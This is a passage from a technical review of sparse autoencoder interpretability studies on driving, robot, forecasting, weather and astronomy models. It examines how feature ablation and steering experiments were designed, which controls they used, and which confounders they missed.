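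The features for a car ahead affected every head, including those for progress and lane keeping. Their effect on the collision scores was much stronger for paths likely to hit the car ahead than for the paths GTRS selected. Selected paths usually avoid collisions, so an analysis of those alone would miss much of what these features do. Comparing candidate paths within a scene also holds the weather, traffic and route fixed, which makes it a natural way to test output tracking in models like GTRS.

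The meaning of a score also affects which values are worth examining. The head for traffic lights gives its maximum score when there is no traffic light, so its highest outputs mix careful driving with scenes where the rule doesn't apply. Motzkus and Bernhard recommend looking at the lowest scores instead, because the model gives those when it detects a violation.

### Suppressing features linked to errors

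In their analysis of GTRS, Motzkus and Bernhard found that feature 177 had a negative influence on several heads. They set this feature to zero, along with features 59 and 71, which correlated closely with it. They then used an external driving score, rather than the model's own predictions, to evaluate the paths that GTRS selected.

| Measure (higher is better) | SAE unchanged | Three features removed |
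|---|---|---|
| Overall driving score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Staying on the road | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Obeying traffic lights | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Progress along the route | 0.638 | 0.538 |

The overall score was also higher than the 0.524 GTRS scored without an SAE. The car stayed on the road more often but made less progress, so the three features seem to have favoured riskier paths. This is evidence that the features as a group had a causal effect, but it doesn't separate their individual effects or show at which scores each was active.

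Inserting an SAE can change the driving score even when no feature is removed. One SAE with 1,024 features raised it to 0.552, and another with 128 features lowered it to 0.418. Removing random sets of three equally active features would show how unusual the improvement to 0.593 is.

### Robot features tied to single episodes

In robot data, the recording itself is a confounder that is easy to overlook. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on π0.5, Physical Intelligence's robot model, using 1,693 episodes of simulated table-top tasks. They called a feature general if it responded to the same kind of event, such as grasping, across many episodes, and memorised if it responded to one episode, one scene or a narrow variant of a task. In one layer, their classifier labelled 2,012 of 2,044 features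 as memorised.

A memorised feature can look highly selective for an action. Suppose there are 200 episodes of 100 frames each, and the top output bin contains the 200 frames with the fastest upward movement. One episode, in which the robot raises a cup to a high shelf, supplies 40 of these. A feature that fires on every frame of that episode and nowhere else has an overall firing rate of 0.5%, but it fires on 20% of the top bin. Its lift is therefore 40, although it responds only to the scene with the shelf.

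Resampling whole episodes reveals the problem, because about 37% of the samples leave out the shelf episode, and in those the feature never fires. Treating each episode as a group gives an adjusted lift of 1, since the feature is on at every output level within its episode. Both checks would be less clear if the feature fired only while the robot lifted that cup. It would then track the movement within its episode, and only new episodes could show that it does not fire during the same movement elsewhere. New episodes may still be too similar, because the simulated tasks share only about 20 visual environments, so it is better to hold out whole scenes or tasks.

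Swann and colleagues labelled 30 features by hand and trained their classifier on four measures, which *Beyond Task Success* later adopted. For the simulated tasks, the estimated probability that a feature is general is

$$P = \sigma(-4.20 + 1.89\,o + 1.80\,c + 0.52\,a - 0.36\,\ell)$$

where $\sigma$ converts the sum into a probability. The measure $c$ is the share of episodes in which the feature fires. The other three are averages over those episodes: $o$ is the number of times it switches on, $a$ its peak activation and $\ell$ the share of the episode that each active period lasts.

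The formula is biased against features that switch on once per episode. If a feature did so in every episode, but weakly and briefly, the formula would give it only about a 38% probability of being general. Swann and colleagues found that the classifier labelled one feature as memorised even though it fired near the start of 73% of episodes, apparently for the robot's resting position. They acknowledge that their counts probably understate the number of general features. The same bias would affect any feature that tracks a rare output, such as an emergency stop that happens at most once in a drive.

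More varied data seemed to produce more general features. In four layers of the model's vision-language part, 2.6% of the features were general in the version trained on simulated tasks, compared with 10.8% in a version trained on real robots with much more varied tasks. The comparison is approximate because each dataset had its own classifier.

### Steering general features

Some general features closely followed the stages of a task. One fired when the robot grasped an object and when it put the object down, so it switched on twice in tasks with one object and four times in tasks with two. Feature 1902 was active while the robot carried an object, and its activation rose roughly in proportion to the robot's closeness to the destination. Another feature responded to pinch grips on thin objects and was about half as active for wider grips. The last two features gave graded responses to position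 and grip, but Swann and colleagues compared the features with video and did not calculate profiles over the model's commands.

The researchers steered two features while the simulated robot was working. Feature 128 is normally active when the gripper is above an object and ready to grasp it. Amplifying it in three tasks made the robot hover above the object without picking it up. Amplifying feature 1902 made the robot skip the grasp and go straight to the destination, in one case pushing a basket out of the way. Both results match the labels they had given the features beforehand.

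Such matches are more convincing than movement alone, because random features also moved the arm when the researchers amplified them strongly. This effect was largest in the early layers of the action expert, the part of π0.5 that produces the movements. Memorised features sometimes pushed the arm in one direction and sometimes apparently replayed a stored behaviour. Many features with clear activation patterns had weak or unpredictable effects, so the two successes are not typical of the whole dictionary.

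### Features that predict the next movement

In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) dispute that robot models mostly contain memorised features. Swann and colleagues trained their SAE on the average of each timestep's vectors, whereas Ahmed and colleagues trained theirs on each vector separately. They chose feature names from a fixed list and kept a name only if it was correct for at least 90% of the feature's firings on new episodes. For OpenVLA, the new episodes included a task that no part of the method had used. Some SAE features passed there, but no neurons, random directions or features with shuffled labels did.

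The two findings can both be true. Ahmed and colleagues show that features with stable meanings exist, but not what share of the dictionary they make up. Separate vectors may not explain the whole difference, because Swann and colleagues found fewer than ten general features per layer when they trained SAEs on individual word vectors and one combined vector per camera.

Some of the names describe the robot's next command, such as whether the arm will move forwards or backwards. This amounts to binning an output by its sign, so this is one of the closest robot experiments to an activation profile. However, a feature can meet the 90% requirement with little lift. If the arm moved down in 85% of frames, a feature that was correct 90% of the time would have a lift of only 1.06. The shuffled labels guard against this, but they don't control for inputs. For example, a feature for the gripper being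 near a bowl would often fire just before the gripper closes.

Ahmed and colleagues fixed some features at high activations while the robot was running. In OpenVLA, this raised the share of steps in the named direction from at most 25% to at least 92% for 12 of 14 features named for movements. Random directions and other features had little effect.

In π0.5 the effect was reversed. Fixing a feature named for movement in the positive direction of one axis reduced the share of such steps from 36% to 6%, while fixing random features gave a share of 48%. The feature predicted the movement correctly but pushed the arm the other way. Linear probes trained to predict the movement gave directions with the same reversal, so the SAE did not cause it. An analyst who labelled this feature from its activation profile alone would get the sign of its causal effect wrong.

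### Features that change at events

Jin and colleagues searched for features that change at particular moments of a task. They reduced the path of the robot's hand to a few keyframes, the fewest points that, when joined by straight lines, reproduce the path within a chosen error. They then grouped the keyframes into events by image, robot state and progress through the task, and kept events that occurred in at least half of a task's episodes. They defined these events from the robot's movements and surroundings, without using the SAE.

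For each feature, they subtracted its average activation in a time window around an event, then measured how closely the result resembled a brief pulse, a step up or a step down. A feature that stays on at a constant level throughout one episode therefore scores zero, which removes the simplest kind of memorised feature. They compared the ranking of features by this score with rankings by average activation near events and by average activation over the whole task.

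The table gives the success rate after the researchers removed one feature at a time, averaged over the top features in each ranking. The π0.5 results are for layer 11 of each part.

| How they chose the features | OpenVLA | π0.5, vision-language part | π0.5, action expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 68.0% | 96.8% | 96.4% |
| Change at events | 48.8% | 94.2% | 0.0% |
| Average activation near events | 63.8% | 94.7% | 0.2% |
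| Average activation over the task | 63.5% | 94.0% | 0.0% |
| Random active features | 68.7% | 95.8% | 88.3% |

In OpenVLA, features that changed at events mattered more than features that were merely very active, and rankings by these two criteria shared only about 5% of their top features. In the action expert, all three rankings found features whose removal stopped the robot from working, so ranking by event timing gave no advantage. Removing the event features also affected other tasks about as much as the task where the researchers found them. These features may be necessary for moving the arm at all, rather than representing one event.

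Success rates also don't capture changes in how the robot moves. In two bowl-placing tasks, Jin and colleagues scaled three highly ranked features and three random ones from the action expert. At 1.5 times its normal activation, one feature raised the bowl's maximum height by 6.1 cm in one task, and another raised it by 7.2 cm in the other, with every attempt successful. The feature that produced the 6.1 cm increase came from the random sample, so the rankings had missed a feature with a useful, graded effect.

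The researchers also tested a physical robot that had to approach either red or yellow chips. Suppressing a feature in layer 17 left the robot's hand farther from the chips named in the instruction, but the effects in earlier layers were noisy. The researchers limited how strongly they changed the features because larger changes might have caused dangerous movements.

### Speed and direction units without an SAE

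Robot movement can be controlled without an SAE. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) examined units in the feedforward layers of OpenVLA and π0, an earlier model from Physical Intelligence. They compared each unit's direction with the model's word vectors to find units related to words such as "fast" or "up". Amplifying such units changed the robot's behaviour in simulation and on a physical arm.

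This resembles an output-weight profile, but the labels are words rather than intervals of movement. A unit close to the word "fast" could affect movement at low speeds, high speeds or both. Swann and colleagues note that such units can also mix several concepts, which is the problem SAEs are meant to reduce. In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues instead used linear probes, which are suitable when the researcher already knows which quantity to look for. Any claim that SAE features are especially useful for controlling a robot needs a comparison with these simpler methods.

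### Using features as a reward

*When Internal Feedback Goodharts* (2026) tested whether SAE features associated with good actions can help choose actions, using Octo-Base, another robot policy, in simulation. The features reflected the task and its stages, were selective for certain actions, and were associated with success in a small pilot. The researchers then generated several candidate sequences of movements, scored each by its SAE features, and carried out the one with the highest score.

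The method found sequences with much higher feature scores than random ones, but the robot succeeded on only one of four random seeds. It also succeeded on one seed with random sequences and on one with scores based on random features. It succeeded on three with the researchers' manual sampling method, and unmodified Octo-Base succeeded on all four.

Four seeds are far too few to estimate a success rate. With one success in four, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 70%, and the difference between one and three successes could easily be chance. The unmodified policy already succeeded on all four seeds, so the feature reward could not have improved the success rate in this test. The experiment mainly shows that raising a feature score does not ensure success.

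One likely reason is that selecting sequences for the highest score changes which examples the analyst sees. A feature may be active during successful grasps in recorded episodes because the gripper is in the right place, but in the selected sequences it may be active for movements that only resemble a grasp. Features can still help with monitoring, where nobody selects actions to raise their activations. For example, Ahmed and colleagues detected failures of π0.5 about as accurately from named features as from the full hidden vectors.

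## Experiments on forecasting and astronomy models

Forecasting and astronomy models output physical quantities, such as air pressure or a galaxy's brightness. When researchers change a feature in one of these models, they can measure the effect in hectopascals or degrees and check whether the altered forecast still obeys the laws of physics. But several studies measure only how much the forecast error changes, which doesn't show whether the forecast went up or down.

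### Ablating features in Chronos

Chronos is a forecasting model that works much like a language model. It normalises each series of values, rounds every value to one of 4,096 bins and treats the bins as its vocabulary of tokens. To forecast, it assigns a probability to each bin, samples one, adds it to the series and repeats. Because of the normalisation, the same token could mean 20°C in one series and 3,000 customers in another. An activation profile over tokens would therefore describe levels relative to each series, unless the analyst converted them back to the original units.

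In *Dissecting Chronos*, Mishra (2026) trained TopK SAEs at six points in a version of Chronos with 710 million parameters. Each SAE had 8,192 features, with 64 active at a time. To label the features, Mishra ran the model on artificial series with known properties, such as upward trends, seasonal cycles and sudden jumps. Mishra labeled each feature with the property that correlated best with its activation, or left it unlabeled if every correlation was weak. Only 17.2% of the features received a label. These labels describe the input series, so they don't show what the model forecasts when a feature is active.

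Mishra then ablated features one at a time in three encoder layers, using data from electricity transformers. The measure of error was the continuous ranked probability score, which compares the whole predicted distribution with the value $y$ that occurred:

$$\text{CRPS}(F,y) = \int \big(F(x) - \mathbf{1}[x \ge y]\big)^2\,dx$$

Here $F(x)$ is the predicted probability of a value no higher than $x$. Lower scores are better, and when the forecast is a single value, the score equals the absolute error.

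| Encoder layer | Features with a label | Median rise in error from one ablation | Largest rise | Error as the number of removed features grew to 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 5 (early) | 4.9% | 0.95 | 26.32 | 7.05 to 21.54 |
| Block 11 (middle) | 25.8% | 1.26 | 38.61 | 2.61 to 25.32 |
| Block 23 (last) | 59.8% | 2.98 | 11.65 | 3.62 to 2.73 |

All 392 single ablations raised the error, and Mishra concludes that every tested feature is causally relevant. The results for the last layer cast doubt on this. In a larger run on that layer, ablating any one of 200 features raised the error by about 2.37, with a standard deviation of only 0.03 across features. Yet the error barely changed, from 3.59 to 3.58, as the number of ablated features grew to 200. A simpler explanation is that inserting the SAE adds about 2.37 to the error, whichever feature is ablated. Mishra doesn't specify whether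 the baseline includes the SAE, and reports no error for the SAE with all its features intact.

A constant effect of this kind can't explain the results in the middle layer, where the largest effect was 30 times the median. A few features there clearly matter a great deal. The early layer had the fewest labelled features and the smallest mean effect, which doesn't fit Mishra's argument that layers with more labelled features are less important causally. The study doesn't compare the effects of labelled and unlabelled features within a layer, which would be a better test of whether the labels predict causal importance.

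The study did not measure effects by output range. An error score also doesn't show whether ablation raised or lowered the forecast. If a feature always lowers the forecast, ablating it will raise the forecast, increasing the error where the forecast was too high and reducing it where the forecast was too low. An analyst could group the test series into bins by their original forecast and plot the signed change in each bin. The main runs used only 256 series with four sampled forecasts for each, so ten bins would hold about 26 series each and the results would be noisy.

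### Separate tests for separate claims

Yıldırım (2026), in *Superposition Is Not Necessary*, trained SAEs on a one-layer version of PatchTST, a smaller forecasting network that reads a series in short overlapping segments, or patches. High activation was a poor sign of a strong effect on the forecast, since amplifying the ten most active features fivefold moved the forecasts by only about 0.031 standard deviations, averaged over eight datasets and four forecast lengths. For the shortest weather forecasts, the shift was 0.029, compared with a typical forecast error of about 0.38.

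*TSAE* (Liu and Xie, 2026) proposes an SAE design for forecasting models and tests it mainly on PatchTST. Some of the SAE's features are shared by all variables, while others are specific to one, such as an electrical transformer's oil temperature. The encoder computes separately whether a feature is active and how strongly. A training penalty discourages the set of active features from changing between similar neighbouring patches.

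They also propose an evaluation procedure that keeps different claims about a feature apart:

- **Coherence, or purity:** whether the feature is active in a consistent set of variables and moments.
- **Physical calibration:** whether its activation follows a measurable property of the input segment, such as its slope or volatility.
- **Forecast sensitivity:** how much the forecast error changes when the feature is removed.

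For feature $i$, the sensitivity is

$$S_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell\big(f(\hat h^{(-i)}), y\big) - \ell\big(f(\hat h), y\big)\right]$$

where $\hat h$ is the SAE's reconstruction, $\hat h^{(-i)}$ is the reconstruction without feature $i$, $f$ turns the hidden vector into a forecast, and $\ell$ is the forecast error. Both terms include the SAE, so the cost of inserting it doesn't count towards the feature's effect. This avoids the problem with the Chronos results.

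Good results on one test did not guarantee good results on another. On one dataset, an SAE with a learned threshold for each feature had the strongest physical correlations of the five designs (0.75, compared with 0.57 for TSAE) but also the largest reconstruction error, 1.8 times that of TSAE. Choosing an SAE by reconstruction error alone would have ruled out the one whose features best matched simple properties of the input.

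In a case study, Liu and Xie plotted the mean activation of four features across equal-frequency bins of a property of the input segment, not of the forecast. Two features correlated with the steepness of the segment (0.74 and 0.72), and two with the volatility of one variable (both 0.60). The researchers had selected these pairs of feature and property for their high correlations, so the plots illustrate the method but don't test it on new data.

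They then removed features of this kind and compared the effect on the forecast with that of removing a control feature, which fired about as often but correlated more weakly with the physical property. The table gives the ratio of the two effects on the three main datasets.

| Feature removed | ETTh1 | ETTh2 | ETTm1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serves all variables | 2.04 | 2.05 | 2.40 |
| Serves one variable | 2.97 | 1.06 | 1.30 |

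The ratios suggest that features with a clear physical meaning often have larger effects, but a ratio of 1.06 is almost no difference. The controls matched the selected features in how often they fired but not in how strongly, so some of the larger effects could come from stronger activations. The researchers measured each effect on only 12 examples where the feature was most active, so the results don't show what the feature does elsewhere in the forecast range.

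### Making a hurricane stronger or weaker

GraphCast offers a more direct test because its output includes a storm's wind and pressure. MacMillan and Ouellette took the feature that best matched the volunteers' cyclone outlines and multiplied its activation by $1+\gamma$, using seven values of $\gamma$ from −0.5 to 0.5. They kept the part of the hidden vector that the SAE could not reconstruct, so $\gamma = 0$ left the forecast unchanged. They started the forecast on 28 August 2021, just before Hurricane Ida intensified rapidly, and repeated the change at every six-hour step for ten days.

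Larger values of $\gamma$ produced stronger winds and lower central pressure, and negative values weakened the storm, but the effect wasn't proportional to $\gamma$. The hurricane kept roughly its usual path and faded after landfall at every setting except the highest, 0.5, where it grew to an unrealistic strength.

A likely reason is that GraphCast uses each forecast as input for the next. A stronger storm in one forecast activates the feature more in the next, so multiplying the activation by 1.5 adds more than it did before. The result of ten days of repeated steering therefore differs from the feature's effect on a single forecast.

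MacMillan and Ouellette also checked whether the altered storms were physically consistent. Around a cyclone, the inward force from the pressure difference should approximately balance the outward forces on the circulating air:

$$g\,\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r} = \frac{v^2}{r} + f v$$

Here $Z$ is the height of a surface of equal pressure, $r$ the distance from the centre, $v$ the speed of the circulating wind, $g$ gravity and $f$ the effect of the Earth's rotation. For moderate interventions, the wind speeds calculated from the pressure field stayed close to those in the forecast, so the feature changed wind and pressure together realistically. However, GraphCast's later layers might also turn other disturbances into a plausible storm, and the researchers did not test this with random directions.

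### When a stronger dose increases the error

Gu and Last used the same SAE to study two other features, one associated with rising air (convection) and one with rotation near the surface (vorticity). They compared each activation $z$ with its normal level $z_0$ at the same place and time of year without a storm, and scaled only the excess:

$$z' = z + (\alpha-1)\max(z-z_0,\,0)$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ changes nothing, and setting $\alpha = 0$ removes the excess. This intervention was applied within 1,500 km of each storm's starting position for seven rapidly intensifying cyclones. Removing the excess reduced the predicted fall in central pressure by a median of 2.5 hPa for the convection feature and 3.0 hPa for the vorticity feature.

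Control features that fired equally often around the globe had a median effect below 0.1 hPa. This comparison is less informative than it looks. Inside the storms, these features were only about 2% as active as the convection features, so removing their activation was almost certain to have a small effect.

Amplifying the features sometimes corrected GraphCast's tendency to predict storms that are too weak. The table shows the error in central pressure (in hPa) for four of the storms as the researchers amplified the convection feature.

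| $\alpha$ | Ida | Haishen | Haiyan | Patricia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 8.87 | 4.87 | 1.81 | 6.56 |
| 1.5 | 7.43 | 2.37 | 1.67 | 6.53 |
| 2 | 5.25 | 7.02 | 4.51 | 6.50 |
| 2.5 | 2.59 | 12.88 | 7.54 | 6.44 |
| 3 | 4.06 | 16.10 | 9.58 | 6.51 |

For Haishen, amplifying the feature made the predicted storm deeper, which reduced the error until the storm became too deep and the error rose again. The feature's effect therefore need not have reversed. The forecast for Patricia hardly changed. For the vorticity feature, the error mostly fell as $\alpha$ rose, and no predicted storm became too deep.

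With the best value of $\alpha$ for each storm, the convection feature reduced the error by a median of 51%. But a forecaster wouldn't know that value in advance. When Gu and Last chose $\alpha$ from the other six storms, the median error was 7.43 hPa, worse than the 6.40 hPa of the original forecasts. With $\alpha$ chosen the same way, the vorticity feature did reduce the error, to a median of 2.54 hPa, although adding the average past error to the forecast did slightly better at 2.28 hPa. On five Southern Hemisphere storms, doubling a group of three convection features changed the error by between −70% and +9%.

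The researchers also doubled the activations of groups of convection and vorticity features during Ida and measured the effect on the cyclone feature that MacMillan and Ouellette had steered. After 48 hours, its total activation around the storm had risen from about 115 to 163 with the convection group and 190 with the vorticity group. All the runs began with the same observed weather, so the feature was tracking GraphCast's predicted storm, not the real one. This still doesn't show whether the feature tracks output or input, because each predicted storm is also the next step's input. The features are all in the same layer, so the amplified ones probably affected the cyclone feature mainly through that input.

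### A heatwave feature with a nearly linear effect

Cheon (2026), in *Beyond Linear Superposition*, steered a feature for European heatwaves in SONNY, another weather model. The SAE's unusual encoder learned a separate response curve for each feature. For five days of the June 2019 heatwave, Cheon added $\alpha$ times the feature's direction to the hidden vectors, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 2. At $\alpha = 2$, the 24-hour forecast for Europe was 1.42°C warmer on average. On each day, a linear fit in $\alpha$ explained more than 99% of the variation in the temperature change.

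Cheon interprets this as evidence that the feature encodes heatwave intensity on a continuous scale. Linearity alone is weak evidence for that, because almost any small change to a smooth network has a nearly linear effect. The change was probably small, since the steering was at most 2, while the absolute activations of all the features added up to 111 on average. Cheon reports no test with random directions, which might have produced equally straight lines. The warming was concentrated in western Europe, where the feature is normally active, which is better evidence for the label. But all five days were very hot, so the experiment can't show whether the feature has the same effect on a mild or cold forecast.

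### Moving a mask without changing the image

AION-1 is a family of astronomy models with 300 million to 3.1 billion parameters. The models convert very different kinds of observation into tokens (*AION-1*, 2025). Kendiukhov (2026) audited them by changing one input at a time and by steering hidden activations (*A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model*).

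AION-1 encodes most single-number quantities as one of 1,024 possible tokens, which divide the data like equal-frequency bins. A shift of ten tokens can therefore be a tiny physical change in a range of values where galaxies are common and a large one where they are rare, so analysts should report effects in physical units.

Redshift, which astronomers use to estimate distance, is an exception. Its tokens are evenly spaced from 0 to 6, but most of the galaxies Kendiukhov tested lie near the bottom of that range. When a prediction is uncertain, small probabilities at high redshifts pull the mean of the predicted distribution upwards. Without spectra, the median error was 0.236 when the mean was used as the prediction and 0.050 when the distribution's median was used. An activation profile could look quite different depending on whether the analyst used the mean or the median as the output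 value.

AION-1 can receive an image along with a detection mask, which is a map of the pixels where the survey's software found an object. Kendiukhov moved the mask by 25 pixels or replaced it with another galaxy's mask, without changing the image. As a placebo, he changed the galaxy's sky coordinate instead. The table gives the effects in units of each quantity's normal spread.

| Reported quantity | Mask moved | Mask replaced | Placebo |
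|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, green light | 0.630 | 0.110 | 0.0004 |
| Brightness, near-infrared light | 20.55 | 9.83 | 0.0047 |
| Size | 1.313 | 0.718 | 0.0025 |
| Ellipticity | 0.435 | 0.931 | 0.0036 |
| Redshift | 0.580 | 0.312 | 0.0028 |

Every quantity changed far more than it did with the placebo. Moving the mask reduced the estimated brightness in green light by a median of 79%, even though all the galaxy's light was still in the image. An analyst could use the same edits to interpret features. If a feature's activation stays the same while the estimated brightness falls sharply, the feature represents something in the image and not the model's output.

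### Pooled and within-object correlations

The mask may have an effect because AION-1 adds up the light inside it. The correlation of 0.38 between predicted brightness and the amount of light inside the mask, measured across all galaxies and graded changes to the mask, is not enough to show this. Bright galaxies have more light inside almost any mask, and the model also predicts that they are brighter, so the correlation can be positive even if changing a particular galaxy's mask to include more light does not raise its predicted brightness.

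For example, suppose a model predicts a brightness of 2 for a faint galaxy and 20 for a bright one, whatever the mask. Two masks on the faint galaxy contain 1 and 2 units of light, and two on the bright galaxy contain 10 and 20. The pooled correlation is 0.88, although the prediction never responds to the mask. To remove differences between galaxies, the analyst subtracts each galaxy's own averages before calculating the correlation:

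$$r_{\text{within}} = \text{corr}\big(x_{ij}-\bar x_i,\; y_{ij}-\bar y_i\big)$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is the light inside mask $j$ on galaxy $i$, and $y_{ij}$ is the prediction.

Kendiukhov describes the pooled correlation of 0.38 as four times the within-object value. That ratio fits the masks from other galaxies, where the within-object correlation was 0.09. Across all nine kinds of mask edit, the within-object correlation was 0.30, so the size of the gap depends on the edits. The prediction had a stronger within-object correlation, 0.47, with how much of the image's centre the mask covered.

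A further test supports the idea that the mask affects AION-1's prediction mainly through whether it marks an object at the centre. In 231 images of overlapping galaxies, Kendiukhov extended the mask to include the neighbours. This added a median of 1.053 units of light, but the predicted brightness changed by only −0.016. Similarly, an SAE feature could have a strong profile over predicted brightness across many galaxies, yet not change when the prediction for one galaxy does.

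### Fifteen dictionaries, one steering test

Kendiukhov then tried to undo the effect of a misplaced mask by steering. For each SAE, he selected the features that were much more active with the correct mask than with a displaced one and combined their directions. He added the result to the hidden vector and calculated the share of the lost brightness that returned:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\hat y_{\text{steered}}-\hat y_{\text{displaced}}}{\hat y_{\text{correct}}-\hat y_{\text{displaced}}}$$

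The three predictions are for the steered model, the displaced mask and the correct mask. The simplest alternative was a difference of means, which is the average hidden vector with correct masks minus the average with displaced ones. Kendiukhov gave every steering direction the same length so that no method could do better just by making a larger change.

The 15 SAEs differed in size, number of active features and random seed. Their recovery ranged from 26% to 75%, with a median of 52%. All of them recovered more than a random direction (13%), but 13 of them recovered less than the difference of means (64%). The random comparison is essential because strong steering can raise the predicted brightness whatever its direction. At higher strengths, a random direction recovered as much as 48%.

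The next table shows the effect of changing only the seed, with 32 features active at a time.

| Features in the SAE | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 62.8% | 63.9% | 45.5% |
| 8,192 | 31.5% | 26.0% | 34.2% |
| 32,768 | 54.2% | 69.7% | 52.2% |

Recovery varied by up to 18 percentage points between seeds. With 32,768 features, one seed recovered more than the difference of means and the other two recovered less. Kendiukhov concludes that one seed isn't enough to tell whether SAEs are useful for steering. That is true for the largest SAEs, but the five with 8,192 features were consistent, since all of them recovered less than 54%.

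The best SAE for steering recovered 74.7% but had the highest reconstruction error of the 15, while the SAE with the lowest error recovered 53.5%. The experiment covers only one layer. The difference of means also has an advantage because it comes from the same contrast that the test is meant to reverse. Choosing features by their measured effects instead of their activations might also have improved the SAEs' results.

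### Association, output range and retraining

The table compares the studies on whether a feature's association predicted its causal effect, whether the effect held across the output range, and whether it persisted after the SAE was retrained.

| Study | Association and effect | Output range | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra, Chronos | Not compared for individual features | Not measured | One SAE per layer |
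| Yıldırım, PatchTST | The most active features had small effects | Average shift only | Not tested for steering |
| Liu and Xie, PatchTST | Effects 1.06–2.97 times those of controls | Only where features were most active | One seed for the ablations |
| MacMillan and Ouellette, GraphCast | The expected direction | Steady direction, but runaway growth at the top setting | One SAE |
| Gu and Last, GraphCast | Mostly the expected direction | Varied greatly between storms | The same SAE |
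| Cheon, SONNY | The expected direction | Nearly linear, on hot days only | One SAE |
| Kendiukhov, AION-1 | Better than random, but usually worse than a difference of means | Not measured | Varied by up to 18 points |

Association was a better guide to the direction of an effect than to its size. The features for cyclones and heatwaves strengthened the events their labels describe, but the researchers selected these few features for their clear associations. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) also selected features by the strength of their association. In the median case, it found an association coefficient more than 100 times the measured effect of a small steering step.

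None of the studies properly tests whether an effect holds across the output range. Testing several steering strengths on one hurricane shows how that forecast responds to different doses. It doesn't show whether the same dose has the same effect on weak and strong storms. For that, the analyst would sort examples by their original forecast, make the same change to each, and average the signed effect in every bin:

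$$\bar\Delta_b = \frac{1}{n_b}\sum_{i\in b}\big(f(x_i') - f(x_i)\big)$$

where $x_i$ and $x_i'$ are the hidden vectors before and after the change. The seven cyclones of Gu and Last are too few to fill such bins, but their different responses suggest that an average over all storms would hide a lot.

Kendiukhov's study is the only one here that repeats steering with retrained SAEs. The two GraphCast studies use the same SAE, so they can't provide independent evidence on whether steering results hold after retraining. Liu and colleagues found that retraining changes which feature best matches cyclones and how closely it matches them. A fair test would select the best-matching feature separately in each new SAE, steer it by the same amount in the hidden space, and compare the changes in wind and pressure.
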